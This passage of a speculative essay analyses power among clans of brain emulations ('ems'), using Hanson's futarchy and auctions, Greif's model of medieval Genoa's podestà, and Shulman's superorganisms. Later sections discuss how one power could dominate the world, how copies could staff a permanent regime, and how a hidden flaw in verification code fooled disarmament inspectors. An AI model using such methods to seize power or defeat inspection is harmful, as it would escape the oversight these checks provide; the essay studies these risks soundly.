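Fear of being expelled next can also deter clans from joining forces against a weaker one. Suppose three clans have 34%, 33% and 33% of the power, and the winners of a dispute can permanently expel the loser. The largest clan could expel one of the others with the help of the third, but it would then outweigh its partner by 34 to 33 and could expel it too. A partner that foresaw this would refuse to help. Medieval lords faced a similar problem in their alliances. In *Feudal Political Economy*, Desierto and Koyama model lords who form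 coalitions through bargaining or conquest and can rebel against them, and derive the conditions under which a realm unites or stays divided.

Ems might also find better ways to enforce promises. Bostrom and Shulman imagine "treaty bots", artificial minds that enforce agreements too complex for an ordinary contract, though they doubt that such enforcement would always help the parties reach an agreement. Two clans could appoint copies of a judge they both trusted. The first majority to sign an enforceable treaty would end the cycle of shifting coalitions, but the excluded clans would then have no hope of joining a new majority until the treaty ended.

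### The cost of lobbying and change

Hanson expects clan coalition politics to make lobbying and change very costly. A standard model shows how large the cost of lobbying could be. Suppose *n* clans compete for a prize worth *V*, such as a monopoly on pipe-laying, and each clan's chance of winning equals its share of all the money spent on lobbying. If each spends what is best for it given what the others spend, then

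$$\text{spending per clan}=\frac{V(n-1)}{n^2},\qquad \text{total spending}=\frac{V(n-1)}{n}$$

With three clans competing for a prize of 90, each spends 20, for a total of 60. With ten clans, the total is 81. The model treats all this spending as waste, which overstates the loss if lobbyists also give officials useful information about pipes. But em clans might fit the model better than human lobbyists do, because they would be rich, well organised and quick to notice a rival's spending.

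Each new coalition might also reroute cooling, rewrite contracts and move tenants. If a change costs the city 30 or more, two clans with 30 each can't gain by taking the third clan's 30, so an equal division is stable. The division (45, 45, 0) is stable only if a change costs at least 45, because the excluded clan and one of the others have just 45 between them and could gain by taking the remaining clan's 45 at any lower cost. A city might deliberately make redistribution expensive and begin with equal shares, but useful reforms would become expensive too.

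### Rules against coalitions

Hanson expects ems to try many policies to limit clan coalition politics. One candidate is to require more than a simple majority. If the clans start with equal shares and a proposal needs a fraction *q* of the votes, the winners can raise their shares by at most

$$\frac{1-q}{q}$$

The losing side can be nearly as large as the winning side under a simple majority rule, but at most 50% as large under a two-thirds rule and about 11% as large under a nine-tenths rule. Anybody can check that such a rule was followed by counting the votes. But under a nine-tenths rule, clans with a little over a tenth of the votes could block a cooling main and demand most of the gain from building it, which is the holdout problem the city's auction was supposed to solve.

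A secret ballot would hinder coalitions less among ems than among humans, because clans would have other ways to check that their partners keep their promises. A clan with 30% of the votes couldn't hide a betrayal, since the total would reveal it. A smaller clan could prove its loyalty in advance by letting its partners put a spur of its chief voter in a safe and see how it would vote. The city could forbid such demonstrations, but the ban would be hard to enforce, because the spurs would have ended and the only remaining witnesses would be the clans that wanted the demonstrations.

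The constitution could require taxes and services to be the same for everyone, so that a majority could take less from the minority. Judges could strike down an openly discriminatory tax, but they would have more trouble with a vibration limit that only one clan's hardware could meet. Hanson says that combinatorial auctions avoid the lobbying that afflicts centralised organisations, and decision markets would take many other choices away from politicians. Clans would then have more reason to lobby over the auction's rules and the outcome measure that the markets use.

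A city could also try to bring out differences within clans. Hanson expects ems to be divided by age, wealth, speed, location, whether their work is physical or virtual, and whether they remember the human era. If each occupation or district elected its own representatives, copies of the same person might back opposing policies. But a clan could move copies into a closely contested district within seconds, so the city would have to tie votes to a long period of residence or work. Such a period is easier to check than an em's loyalties, and the requirement fits well with counting subjective time since the last election.

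### Nepotism

A human official who favours relatives can find jobs for perhaps a dozen of them, while an em official has up to a billion copies, many of them well qualified. Hanson considers clan nepotism a worse problem than family nepotism is today, and thinks ems would need strong policies to suppress it. He also expects ems to rely less on professional experts, because clan loyalty could make expert judgment unreliable. For example, a pipe's safety certificate is much less trustworthy if the engineers who built the pipe and those who certified it are copies of the same person.

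Hiding applicants' identities wouldn't achieve much, since most ems would recognise their own way of answering a question. A cap on any clan's share of a department would be easier to enforce, because the city could check applicants' copy records, as it would when grouping auction bids by clan. The loss of output might be modest. If the best clan produces 110 per worker and other clans produce 100, a 25% cap lowers average output from 110 to 102.5, or about 7%. But a cap wouldn't stop two managers from different clans from hiring each other's copies.

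Copying offers a better test of such favours. Hanson notes that archived copies can help establish what somebody knew and intended. An auditor could take an archived copy of a manager from just before a hiring decision and make a thousand spurs of it. Half would get the original files, and half would get the same files with the applicants' clans switched. If the spurs' choices follow the clan rather than the qualifications, the safe reports a violation. A human court cannot rerun a decision in this way. The auditor would need access to the manager's mind, though, and the test would miss a manager who had agreed beforehand on another signal, such as a phrase in the application.

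Simulations could also deter bribery. Hanson expects ems to agree to spend occasional periods in simulations they can't tell from reality, and to be especially loyal in unusual situations because they suspect a test. An em official who received an extraordinary bribe might report it. Small, routine favours would be less likely to seem like tests, and they might cause most of the harm.

Elections have reduced this kind of favouritism among human clans. In *Elections Reduce Local Capture*, Guo and Yao (2024) used data from 1986 to 2018 on Chinese villages where elections began at different times. Before elections, members of the largest organised lineage held more offices and more land per head than other clans, and afterwards these advantages disappeared. That is encouraging, but no lineage could enlarge its vote by making copies. The elections were also introduced by higher authorities that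 didn't depend on any one village's clans, and an em city-state would have no such authority above it.

Rules about clans can also make clans more important. Schatz argues in *Modern Clan Politics* that the state in Kazakhstan kept clan divisions alive by giving them practical political meaning, and that clans were politically useful above all because people could conceal them. Em clans would be much easier to identify, but they could still hide their deals with each other easily. If a city used clan membership to cap jobs, divide votes and assign fines, an em who cared mainly about its team would have reason to follow its clan's politics.

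## Whether these institutions could keep clans in balance

Clans would have fewer things to fight over in a city that used auctions and decision markets. If two clans want the same block near the centre, the auction gives it to whichever bid fits the most valuable layout, so neither clan needs to look for allies in the legislature. If they disagree about whether a trunk line would pay for itself, they can bet on it, and the clan that is wrong loses money. A majority could still give a partner the block or the pipe-laying contract, but it would usually have to change a rule first.

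Someone would still have to define the outcome measure, set the auction's rules, certify the results, and command the force that makes everyone comply. Clans that lost their influence over individual blocks and pipes would have more reason to compete for these powers.

### Accurate forecasts for a partisan measure

Suppose a city of three clans, A, B and C, must choose between policies P and Q, and traders know exactly what each clan would earn under each policy.

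| Policy | A | B | C | Total income | Income of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 | 60 |
| Q | 40 | 40 | 0 | 80 | 80 |

If the outcome measure is total income, the market prices P at 90 and Q at 80, and the city adopts P. If A and B write the measure to count only their own income, the market prices P at 60 and Q at 80, and the city adopts Q. The forecasts are perfect in both cases. Because accurate markets help whoever controls the measure get what they want, eliminating selection bias and manipulation would only help A and B take C's income more reliably.

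C might be able to avoid Q by paying A and B to accept P. If the city adopts P and C pays A and B 11 each, A and B end up with 41 each and C keeps 8, so all three do better than under Q. Where clans can enforce such deals, the city gets the more productive policy, but C still loses 22 of its 30.

A and B could write the measure to favour themselves without naming any clan. If C's members all work at the edge of the city, A and B could count only income earned in the centre and say the aim is to encourage density. Futarchy's courts are supposed to strike down measures written to favour a particular policy, but they would find this one harder to condemn than a measure that excluded C by name.

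Controlling the official figures would work nearly as well. Suppose the measure is still total income, but A and B appoint the auditors, who will overstate income under Q by 11. Traders are paid according to the official figure, so those who expect the fraud will price Q at 91, and Q will beat P.

The auction's rules leave a similar opening, because they can put every block to its most valuable use without settling who should get the rent. If winning bids bring in 90, the city could give each of three clans 30, or it could spend 45 on clan A's district and 45 on clan B's. The same tenants would occupy the same places either way. Hanson suggests in *City By Combo Auction* that futarchy could remove some of the remaining opportunities for corruption. It might stop an official from rigging a vibration limit, but whoever writes the outcome measure would still have to settle the larger dispute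 over rent.

All of this assumes that the city acts on the results of its markets and auctions. MetaDAO's traders approved a buyout that then didn't happen, and an em city would have more dangerous ways to keep a decision from being carried out. A clan that controls the power supply can switch off both the exchange and the emulations trading on it.

### Supermajorities, shares and auditors

A city could require a large majority to change the measure. If A, B and C each have a third of the votes, a three-quarters rule would protect C, but a two-thirds rule wouldn't, because A and B have exactly two-thirds between them. A three-quarters rule would also protect the city's original measure, so if A and B founded the city and wrote the measure to favor themselves, C couldn't change it without their votes. The rule would also have to cover the auction's rules and the appointment of auditors, or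 A and B would use whichever was easiest to change.

A measure that is hard to change also goes out of date. In an economy that doubles every three weeks, new kinds of income could outgrow everything in the original definition within a few months. Updating the definition would then need the consent of clans that gain from leaving the new income out, and they could demand payment for agreeing.

Tradable shares in the city's profit would give A and B a reason to care about the total. Suppose the city pools a fraction *t* of everyone's income and pays it out as dividends, and each clan owns a third of the shares. A still gets 30 under P. Under Q, it gets

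$$40(1-t)+\frac{80t}{3}$$

which is less than 30 only if *t* is more than three-quarters. The city would have to pool most of its income to change A's mind, and clans would then keep little of what any extra work earned. A smaller pool would be enough if Q gained A and B less or wasted more.

Trading could also undo the effect. If A and B sold their shares to investors elsewhere, they would prefer Q however large the pool was. The city could make each clan keep a minimum holding, but then the shares wouldn't be fully tradable. The investors would prefer P, because they would earn dividends on 90 instead of 80. Hanson expects hostile takeovers to get more support in an em economy, so an investor might buy a badly run city and switch it to P. But A and B would have to honour the sale, and they might not if they commanded the police.

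Outside auditors could stop the false report that made Q look better. But an outsider might be hard to find, since the leading clans would probably have members in every large city. An auditor from a rare clan would have fewer relatives to favour, but Hanson expects the leading clans to discriminate against rare ones, so this auditor might depend on them for its next job. Honest auditors would also be no help against a measure that openly counts only the income of A and B, since they would correctly certify it.

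### What leaving would cost

C could also move to another city. Suppose it could earn 30 a year there, and moving would cost the equivalent of 12 a year. C will stay only if A and B leave it at least 18. Under Q, C would leave, and A and B would lose whatever part of their 80 depended on its work. C's ability to leave therefore limits what A and B can take from it to roughly the cost of moving.

Sending the minds would be cheap, but many ems would lose a lot by leaving their partners. If a kilo-em, which runs at 1,000 times human speed, moved 1,000 km away, its signals would take about 6.7 milliseconds to reach its old colleagues and return. To the em, that would feel like a pause of nearly seven seconds before every reply. It could slow down to 16 times human speed to talk naturally, but its work would then take more than 60 times as long.

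Ems in large labour markets might avoid this by moving as a team. Hanson expects such teams to start together, end or retire together, and almost never break up, so they may find it easiest to leave. But a typical team would draw on many clans, since clans would keep their own members apart. In the example, clan C needs to leave, and that would break up every team with a member from C unless the other members' clans let C take copies of them along.

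C would also have commitments in the city, such as leases, hardware, and loans it had guaranteed for its members. It would lose any option to keep renting a space below the going price, and it wouldn't receive the auction's compensation for tenants, because the city pays that only when the city itself revokes the option.

Some of these costs would fall if C left gradually. Suppose it keeps doubling every three weeks along with the economy but puts all its new members elsewhere. After nine weeks, only an eighth of the clan would still live in the old city, and C wouldn't have broken any leases. The threat might influence A and B well before then, because they would see demand for space weaken almost at once. Leaving gradually would be little comfort to the members left behind, since nine weeks is about 170 years to a kilo-em.

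A and B could also use force, by cutting the city's outgoing connections or holding C's retirees and stored copies hostage. Hanson thinks most ems would fear "mind-theft", in which somebody steals a copy to enslave it, torture it or extract its secrets. C could keep up-to-date copies of its members in other cities, though this wouldn't rescue those already captured. C would also have only a few large cities to move to, and A and B might be just as powerful in whichever one it chose.

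### How rival clans kept the peace in Genoa

Medieval Genoa faced much the same problem. It had rich clans and elected officials, but nobody strong enough to make the clans obey. In *Building a State*, Avner Greif (2006) explains the city's history by asking when each clan would do better to keep the peace than to attack. Economists call an arrangement "self-enforcing" if everyone has a reason to stick to it, given what they expect others to do.

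Shortly after 1096, the Genoese formed a commune under elected consuls. Two clans, the Manecianos and the Carmadinos, had the resources to launch large pirate raids and win trading privileges abroad. These privileges, such as lower customs duties and the use of foreign ports, were the way to get rich in the long run. But they reduced the gains from piracy, because Genoa had to stop raiding the rulers who granted them.

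Let *I* be the city's yearly income from privileges and *R* its income from joint raids. A clan receives a share *λ* of both. If it attacks its rival, it wins with probability *s* and takes all of *I*, but the joint raids end. Let *k* be the cost of the war, spread over later years. Leaving out what clans spend on arms, a simplified version of Greif's condition for peace is

$$\lambda(I+R)\ \ge\ sI-k$$

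Suppose two clans split the income equally, *I* and *R* are both 40, and *k* is 5. Peace gives each clan 40 a year, while even certain victory would give it only 40 − 5 = 35. If new privileges raise *I* to 100 and reduce *R* to 10, peace gives each clan 55 and certain victory would give it 95. To stay safe, each clan has to arm enough to keep its rival's chance of winning at or below 60%.

The larger prize therefore makes both clans spend more on weapons, so each prefers fewer privileges than would make the city richest. Greif argues that this is why Genoa stayed peaceful from 1099 to 1154 but expanded its trade slowly, while its clans built fortified enclaves with towers. A comparison with Pisa suggests that a balance of power can hold back growth. Pisa had at most 60% of Genoa's population but won privileges from Byzantium to Spain. One clan, the Visconti, dominated it and could pursue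 trade without worrying about a rival at home.

In 1154 the German emperor Frederick Barbarossa marched into Italy. A clan that seized Genoa might have to face him alone, so the city was less worth seizing. If this cut the prize in the example from 100 to 80, a clan with a 70% chance of winning would get 0.7 × 80 − 5 = 51 from an attack, less than the 55 it gets from peace. The clans served together as consuls for the first time in 49 years and won privileges around the Mediterranean. Long-distance trade in the following decade peaked at 14 times its 1155 level.

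By 1164 the threat had receded, but the wealth it had helped create was still there to fight over. Civil war broke out that year among the families that had just been governing together. The fighting lasted until 1169, then resumed in 1189 and continued until 1194.

### A governor with just enough force

In 1194 Barbarossa's son, Henry VI, demanded Genoese ships for an attack on Sicily. The Carmadinos refused to take part and threatened to set up their own commune. The emperor's agent proposed an outside governor, called a podestà, and both clans then joined the campaign. When this podestà died, the Genoese appointed another without asking the emperor, and kept the office after defying him.

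The podestà led the city's forces, judged cases and ran the administration, usually for one year. A council chosen by district appointed the podestà, so that no clan could control the choice. During the term, neither the podestà nor close relatives could marry, buy property or do business in Genoa, or even socialise with the Genoese. Afterwards the podestà had to stay for 15 days while auditors reviewed the year and imposed any fines. The podestà then had to leave with all the soldiers and stay away for several years.

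Greif rejects two simpler explanations of why this worked. The historian Vito Vitale thought the podestà was just an administrator and the gains from cooperation kept the peace, but those gains had not prevented civil war under the consuls. Jacques Heers credited the podestà's military power, but a podestà strong enough to subdue both clans could have taken the city, and none tried.

In Greif's model, the podestà is weaker than either clan but strong enough to tip a fight between them. Suppose one clan attacks, and the podestà and the other clan together have an 80% chance of defeating it. With a wage of 20 and a cost of fighting of 4, the podestà can expect

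$$0.8\times 20-4=12$$

from defending the city. The attacker could offer a bribe instead, but once it has won, it will pay only enough to stop the podestà from turning on it. If the podestà would have a 10% chance of beating the victor and taking a city worth 100, that is 0.1 × 100 − 4 = 6. Defending pays better.

A stronger podestà would be less trustworthy. If more soldiers raised the two chances to 90% and 30%, defending would be worth 14, but the attacker would have to pay 26. The podestà would help only if the clan under attack fought back, which would give that clan a reason to fight. With both against it, the attacker would have a 20% chance of winning, and its expected gain in the earlier example would fall to 15, below the 55 it gets from peace.

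Genoa's long-distance trade grew by at least 6% a year from 1191 to 1214, up from 3% over the previous three decades. By 1314 it was worth more than 46 times as much as in 1160.

The podestà kept the clans evenly matched but had no reason to weaken them. The clans went on building fortifications, recruiting supporters and teaching their members to take revenge, while the city they might capture grew richer. Other families made money from trade and formed armed factions. Clans also merged with allied families into *alberghi*, groups that shared a surname and a formal contract. From 1311 Genoa tried submitting to stronger rulers, and after 1339 the podestà system no longer kept the peace. Genoa had 39 revolts and civil wars over the next 200 years.

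Property had some protection from the fighting. After losing to Venice in 1381, Genoa couldn't repay its debts and gave its creditors control of various taxes. The creditors organised themselves as the Bank of San Giorgio, which came to run most of the towns Genoa ruled. Machiavelli observed that anyone who took power in Genoa had to respect the bank's rights, because it had "arms, money, and influence". Investors in an em city's profits would need similar power, because a share certificate alone wouldn't stop A and B from choosing Q.

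### Doubts about Greif's account

Clark (2007), an economic historian, reviewed the book that contains Greif's chapter and doubted that its method could explain much. He argues that once Greif adds norms, beliefs and esteem to self-interest, the theory can fit almost any institution and no longer makes predictions that could fail. He thinks the analysis of the podestà in particular is "fraught with the danger of conflating conjecture and fact". The blog post *Is Game Theory of Any Value for the Historical Analysis of Institutions?* reprints the main passages of the review.

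Clark's criticism is strong where Greif's argument depends on what people would have done. The balance relies on the podestà abandoning a clan that refused to fight, and peaceful years leave little evidence of whether anyone expected him to. The criticism is weaker against Greif's account of the consuls, because there he can compare Genoa with Pisa and check who held office before and after Barbarossa arrived. Still, one pair of cities and a few turning points can't rule out other explanations.

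Greif also simplifies by treating each clan as a single actor. He notes that conflict within clans sometimes occurred and cites a member of the Embriaco family, part of the Maneciano clan, who in 1144 had to swear not to harm another. Van Doosselaere, in *Commercial Agreements and Social Dynamics in Medieval Genoa*, finds that before the end of the 13th century most long-distance traders filled several roles, and that their contracts encouraged varied ties. These ties may have given some Genoese reasons to keep the peace that a two-clan model leaves out. The clans' origins are also uncertain. Both claimed descent from the early viscounts, whom Filangieri (2010) calls "an open problem" in *Famiglie e gruppi dirigenti a Genova (secoli XII-metà XIII)*.

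The later disorder may not have reached all of Genoa's government. Shaw (2018), in *Principles and Practice in the Civic Government of Fifteenth-Century Genoa*, finds that the government generally worked by consensus from 1435 to 1464, even as rivals fought to become doge, the city's head of state. A count of revolts can therefore make a city look less governable than it was. The finding also suggests that habits of shared administration can continue after the balance of power among the city's leaders has failed.

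### What carries over to ems

Greif's model treats each clan as a single actor, which would fit em clans better than Genoese ones because em clans would be more united. Growth alone wouldn't necessarily upset the balance between them. If income, the gains from cooperation and the cost of war all doubled together, clans would have no more reason to attack than before. The balance is at risk when new wealth is easy to seize, as pipes and central blocks would be. Workers might be less tempting to seize. Hanson points out that low em wages leave little profit in owning slaves, because an em's work would be worth only a little more than the cost of its hardware and power.

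A rival city could make clans cooperate, as Barbarossa did. But Greif notes that this works only if the outsider can't ally with one side, and a rival city full of A's copies might help A.

Copying would make it easier to find a neutral podestà but harder to limit the podestà's force. The city could start each term with the same archived em from a rare clan, who would have no memory of local friendships or past favours. However, a bribe that worked on that em once would probably work again each term. The city would also have to limit the podestà's hardware, since a governor with spare computers could copy an army. The length of the term would be as hard to set as futarchy's deadlines, because a calendar year would give a kilo-em plenty of time to make friends, but a subjective year would be too short to oversee any building work.

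Allied em clans could form *alberghi* too. *Families, alliances, clientage and urban space* (Bezzina, 2023) describes the Genoese ones as a way for associated families to control city space. In an em city, allies could do this legally by bidding for adjoining blocks as a package. The auction would treat the package like any other valuable combination, even if the blocks were valuable because together they surrounded the power station.

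Elsewhere in Europe, large kin groups lost importance over several centuries. Greif attributes this partly to the church, which banned marriage between relatives, sometimes to the seventh degree, and partly to guilds, universities and other bodies that people could rely on instead of kin. An em city can't weaken clans through marriage rules, because clans grow by copying. It could make ems less dependent on their clans by giving teams and firms more responsibility, such as holding leases and guaranteeing loans.

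### When the balance would enforce itself

Greif's condition extends to any number of clans. Let *S* be a group of clans that might try to seize the city, $y_i$ what each member *i* now earns, $p_S$ the group's chance of success, $V$ what the city would be worth to it, and $c_S$ the cost of trying. No group has a reason to attack if

$$\sum_{i\in S} y_i\ \ge\ p_S V-c_S\qquad\text{for every } S$$

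Suppose seizing the city is worth its full income and any attempt costs 10. Under P, a single clan stays peaceful if its chance of success is at most (30 + 10)/90, or 44%, and a pair stays peaceful if its chance is at most (60 + 10)/90, or 78%. Under Q, C has no income to lose, so it stays peaceful only if its chance is at most 10/80, or 12.5%. A and B can therefore keep Q only if they also keep C weak, so a peace that nobody has reason to break may still be unfair.

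The safeguards affect different parts of this condition. The option to leave lowers *V*, because a conqueror gains less from a city whose people have gone, as long as the conqueror can't hold their minds hostage. A podestà who joins whoever is under attack lowers $p_S$. Dividends raise $y_i$ for clans that might otherwise have nothing to lose. A supermajority rule does none of these things by itself, and matters only if enough clans would fight for it, or at least stop working, when A and B broke it.

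The condition must also hold as clans grow. A clan that grew only slightly faster than an equal rival could soon outweigh it. Speed-weighted votes could make this worse by rewarding clans for buying hardware that could also run soldiers. The city would need to keep voting hardware separate from the machines that run its police, power and network, and spread control of those machines among clans that don't trust one another.

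Venice suggests that a ruling group can maintain rules that limit its own power. In *Constraining Elites*, Smith and Al-Bawwab (2016) argue that Venice's dispersed power, complicated elections, term limits and oaths remained effective because the patricians had incentives to monitor and constrain abuses. Em clans would have such incentives as long as each expected to be in the minority sometimes. Shifting coalitions cause a lot of lobbying, but they would help sustain that expectation.

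Decision markets could also help by forecasting how each proposed rule would change the chance that some clan controls more than, say, 40% of the city's hardware a year later. Traders might notice the danger long before the legislature did. A clan approaching 40% would want to drop that forecast from the official measure, so the city would have to include it while every clan was still well below 40%.

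## What would favour a single authority

Even if every clan held less than 40% of a city's hardware, a ruler could still command that hardware in everyone's name, or a neighbouring city could outgrow the rest. Either danger could arise without the other. One ruler could dominate a city while the other cities stayed independent, or one power could dominate all the cities while clans still quarrelled within each. Hanson has long thought that strong rulers would be more feasible in an em city than in a human one. More recently, he has begun to worry that futarchy could help one government take charge of the whole world.

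### Ruling one city

Hanson expects em rulers to have three advantages: they can run faster than their subjects, put their own spurs in trusted posts, and use safes to reassure wary citizens.

A ruler who runs faster than potential rivals has more time to plan. If the clans' leaders run at 1,000 times human speed and the ruler at a million times, the ruler has 50 subjective minutes to plan a response while a leader plotting against the ruler speaks a sentence lasting three subjective seconds. Running the ruler at that speed costs about as much as running 1,000 such leaders, which is trivial in a city of billions.

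Speed wouldn't help a ruler listen, though, since a ten-minute briefing from a clan leader would seem to last a week. Advisers as fast as the ruler would have to be within 15 metres to talk naturally, so an attacker would know where to cut the coolant. The ruler would also age quickly. Hanson expects ems to become too inflexible to compete after a few subjective centuries, and a ruler at a million times human speed would live through 300 years in under three hours. It would make more sense for the ruler to live at an ordinary pace and speed up in emergencies. Speed would protect a ruler mainly if nobody else could buy it, and a coalition of clans could afford a fast team too.

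Spurs could reduce a ruler's risk of betrayal by subordinates. Human dictators depend on ministers and guards who may want to take power, while a spur starts with the ruler's own aims and ends before it can build a following. Suppose 100 officials each have a 1% chance of turning on the ruler in a given month. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is about 63%. If they are copies who all decide alike, the chance is only 1%, but all 100 would rebel together. The two arrangements are about equally dangerous if a lone traitor has a 1% chance of overthrowing the ruler. Copies are safer if that chance is higher, as it probably would be for the head of the guard.

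A ruler's copies may also do the work less well, since a good ruler may be a mediocre engineer. A police chief who is a new spur each day can follow a long conspiracy only through notes left by earlier spurs.

Safes could make a ruler less frightening. If clans suspect the ruler of planning to seize their computers, their spurs could read the ruler's files in a safe and report only whether they found such a plan. This check would miss any plan the ruler might make later, and a clan that learned of a plan would still need some way to act on it.

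Plotters could use safes as well. Much of a dictator's security comes from the danger of confiding in the wrong person. In a city where clans routinely negotiate in safes, a plotter's spur could describe a coup to a potential ally's spur inside a safe that releases only a yes or no. If the answer is no, the spurs end and the ally never learns the question. A hundred clan leaders could discover this way that they all want the ruler gone. The ruler would therefore want to control who certifies safes and who may use them.

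Each of these tools would help a ruler who already controls the city's hardware more than it would help one of several equal clans trying to take control. Hanson's claim therefore seems a stronger reason to expect an em dictatorship to last than to expect one to arise.

Decision markets could help such a ruler too, because anonymous traders can report bad news that ministers would hide. The markets could also forecast whether the city would do better under someone else. In *A Virtuous Governance Cycle*, Hanson asks how reliably a system of government or a ruler would give way to a more competent successor with similar goals. A profit-seeking owner might accept a forecast that the city would do better under someone other than its hired manager. A ruler who wants to stay in power could avoid asking the markets about a replacement while still consulting them on other questions.

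### Better government and bigger governments

A larger government can standardise more rules, protect more trade and share the cost of research, but it has to reconcile more interests and supervise more officials. In *Futarchy Futurism*, posted on Overcoming Bias around December 2024, Hanson reasoned that futarchy would reduce these difficulties, so organisations would grow, governments would take on more of social life, and the world might get bigger alliances or even a world government.

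A simple model shows how far costs would have to fall. Suppose there are 12 equal cities and *n* of them share a government. Let each city's net gain from sharing be

$$g\ln n-k(n-1)$$

where *g* measures the benefits of size and *k* its costs. The gain is highest when *n* = *g*/*k*. With *g* set to 2, the results are:

| Cost of size, *k* | Best number of cities per government | Governments in the world | Net gain per city |
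|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 0.39 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 3 | 1.27 |
| 1/6 | 12 | 1 | 3.14 |

Halving the cost of size produces larger blocs but still leaves three of them. The cost has to fall to a sixth of its original level before one government suits everybody. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how better governance can make governments bigger without making a single government the best size.

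One of Hanson's readers pointed out that futarchy could also raise the benefits of size. Larger decisions attract more trading, so large organisations would get better advice than small ones, and people would entrust more decisions to them. Suppose a new coolant has an expected value of 3 million to each of the 12 cities, and testing it properly costs traders 4 million. If each city spends a third of the expected value on subsidies, as Hanson has suggested, one city can offer only 1 million, but all 12 together can offer 12 million, which is enough to pay for the tests.

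The cities could pool their subsidies by contract and stay independent, although each would be tempted to let the others pay and then use the market price. Independent cities might also try several coolants, and they could learn more from the results than from any forecast. The same reader worried that this variety would be lost, because an organisation that kept an unusual culture would get worse advice.

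### Hanson's warning

About a year after *Futarchy Futurism*, Hanson wrote in *Beware Competent World Govt* that the earlier post had missed the most worrying case, a "competent mal-valued world government". He had previously worried that a world government might decay, destroy civilisation or forbid people to settle other planets. These dangers seemed distant because existing forms of government work badly at large scales and people resist them. But a world government using futarchy might work well enough to last.

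Hanson's example is a world futarchy whose goal is to preserve itself for as long as possible while pleasing its residents. Such a government might be very good at preventing rivals. Suppose traders give it a 90% chance of surviving the next century if it breaks up a fast-growing city, and 85% if it doesn't. A futarchy adopts the policies that traders expect to advance its goal, so it would break up the city, perhaps long before anyone there thinks of rebelling. Meanwhile, its culture could slowly become less able to sustain itself, and Hanson fears this would "shrink us comfortably toward extinction". He still thinks a large futarchy with a long-term goal incompatible with collapse might be what civilisation needs.

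Hanson's post *Dangers of Competent Governance* gives a historical reason for concern. He suggests that most ancient governments ran only a small part of society because they were bad at running more. The exceptions, such as Egypt and China, had large irrigation works that needed coordination. Elsewhere, governments' incompetence left room for competition, which weeded out customs that didn't work. Hanson, who tends to think present governments do too much, concedes that a successful futarchy would lead to "a lot more governance".

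He expects competent governments to vary more in how well they survive. Those with bad goals would decline faster and those with good goals would thrive, which would be painful at first but beneficial in the long run. That optimism depends on having several governments. If 12 governments each have an independent 50% chance of having a good goal, the chance that at least one does is 99.98%. A single world government would have only a 50% chance, and no better-run neighbour could take over if it failed.

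One reader of Hanson's warning doubted that the problem would arise, replying that the United Nations, the World Trade Organization, NATO and the European Union are all getting weaker. There would be few em cities, so an agreement would need fewer parties, but each city would give up far more power than a member of those bodies does.

### Superorganisms

A group of copies might dominate the world without inventing a better form of government. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, calls a group of related ems a "superorganism" if each member is ready to sacrifice itself for the group's shared aims. Members would accept deletion whenever a fresh copy could do the job better, which demands more than the trust Hanson expects within clans.

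That willingness has economic uses. The group could save a worker at its most alert, run a copy for each short task, and delete the copy before it tired. It could teach a million copies in different ways and use only the best-trained one to make the next generation. It could also sell the labour of an improved worker without needing courts to prevent piracy, because the copies would refuse to multiply beyond what the group wanted.

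In a market where wages barely cover hardware, a small advantage could be decisive. If an ordinary em earns 102 and costs 100 to run, and a superorganism's member earns 105, the superorganism can bid the cost of hardware up to 104 and still make a profit. Ordinary ems can then no longer pay for the hardware they run on. Only a few of the original humans would need to have the right attitude to being copied. Shulman cites a survey in which over a third of philosophers leaned towards thinking that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere.

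The same attitude to deletion could change war. Shulman imagines a power that can destroy its rival with a surprise attack but will lose 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. Ems who care about their own survival would see this as a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could treat the losses as ordinary deletions and replace them on new hardware built with the spoils.

Attacking a rival works much better between two powers than among several. Suppose three cities each have a size of 100. If A destroys B but shrinks to 10, C is then ten times A's size. At one doubling every three weeks, A needs about ten weeks to get back to 100, unless it captures a great deal from B's ruins, and by then C has grown to 1,000. A superorganism that cares about its long-term influence should therefore hesitate to attack while there is a third city. The danger would be greatest once only two powers remained.

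Shulman describes a government that keeps internal control by copying one saved em billions of times to staff its army, police and bureaucracy. It replaces each copy with a fresh one after a short period of work, so the copies' opinions never drift. Such a government could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that both evolution and human organisations achieve strong loyalty mostly on small scales. Values are more uniform within one brain than within a species, and within a firm than within a nation. Parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, and finding and removing the resulting differences in values can take a lot of resources. Constantly going back to one saved em would lose much of what its copies learn in different jobs, because there may be no way to merge their minds. Property, contracts and trade can supply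 most of the gains from cooperation with fewer resources. Hanson concludes that Shulman has shown, at most, that em organisations would be somewhat larger than today's.

This is a good argument against a superorganism that does all the world's work, but a weaker one against a superorganism that supplies only the police. A thousand clans could specialise and innovate while a single lineage of copies enforced the law, and that lineage could tolerate falling behind in engineering. Bostrom's definition of a singleton allows for this, since the agency at the top has to control threats to its supremacy but not every detail of the economy.

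### Inspectors from both sides

Rival superorganisms might also unite by treaty. Two cities would both gain from banning a dangerous weapon, but each suspects that the other would build it in secret. Shulman proposes joint inspection teams made of copies from both sides. The inspectors would all see the same sensor data and run inside a program whose code anyone can read. Each would have a separate way to warn the world of a violation. Their messages would be short and public to prevent hidden codes. Regularly resetting the inspectors to a saved state would stop them from carrying military secrets home. Many superorganisms could join this system and combine into a singleton without any conquering the others.

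Experts may miss deliberate flaws even in readable code. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes a 2015 programming contest on nuclear disarmament. Entrants wrote software that turned a secret measurement of a warhead into a yes or no, as a safe would, and tried to hide a flaw from expert readers. The winning program changed how many bytes it analysed, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a real warhead. A city that cheated this way could claim to have dismantled weapons it still had. A stricter programming language might have blocked the trick, but experts can misunderstand code in strict languages too.

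Deposits could back up the inspectors. Assadi describes a proposal for environmental treaties in which each country hands over a large sum in advance and loses it if it breaks the agreement. If cheating would gain a city 30 and inspectors would catch it 60% of the time, the deposit must be at least 30/0.6 = 50. Em cities would have to invest the deposit so that it keeps up with the gains from cheating, which might double every three weeks. Somebody would also have to hold the deposit, and a holder strong enough to keep the money from every member might be the single authority the treaty was meant to avoid. Cryptographic escrow, which releases funds by program, might eventually remove the need for a holder.

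Such a treaty concentrates more power if members cannot leave. It is an agreement among equals if each city keeps its own army and can withdraw, but if the inspectors can stop a city from withdrawing, they have begun to act as a singleton.

### War between em cities

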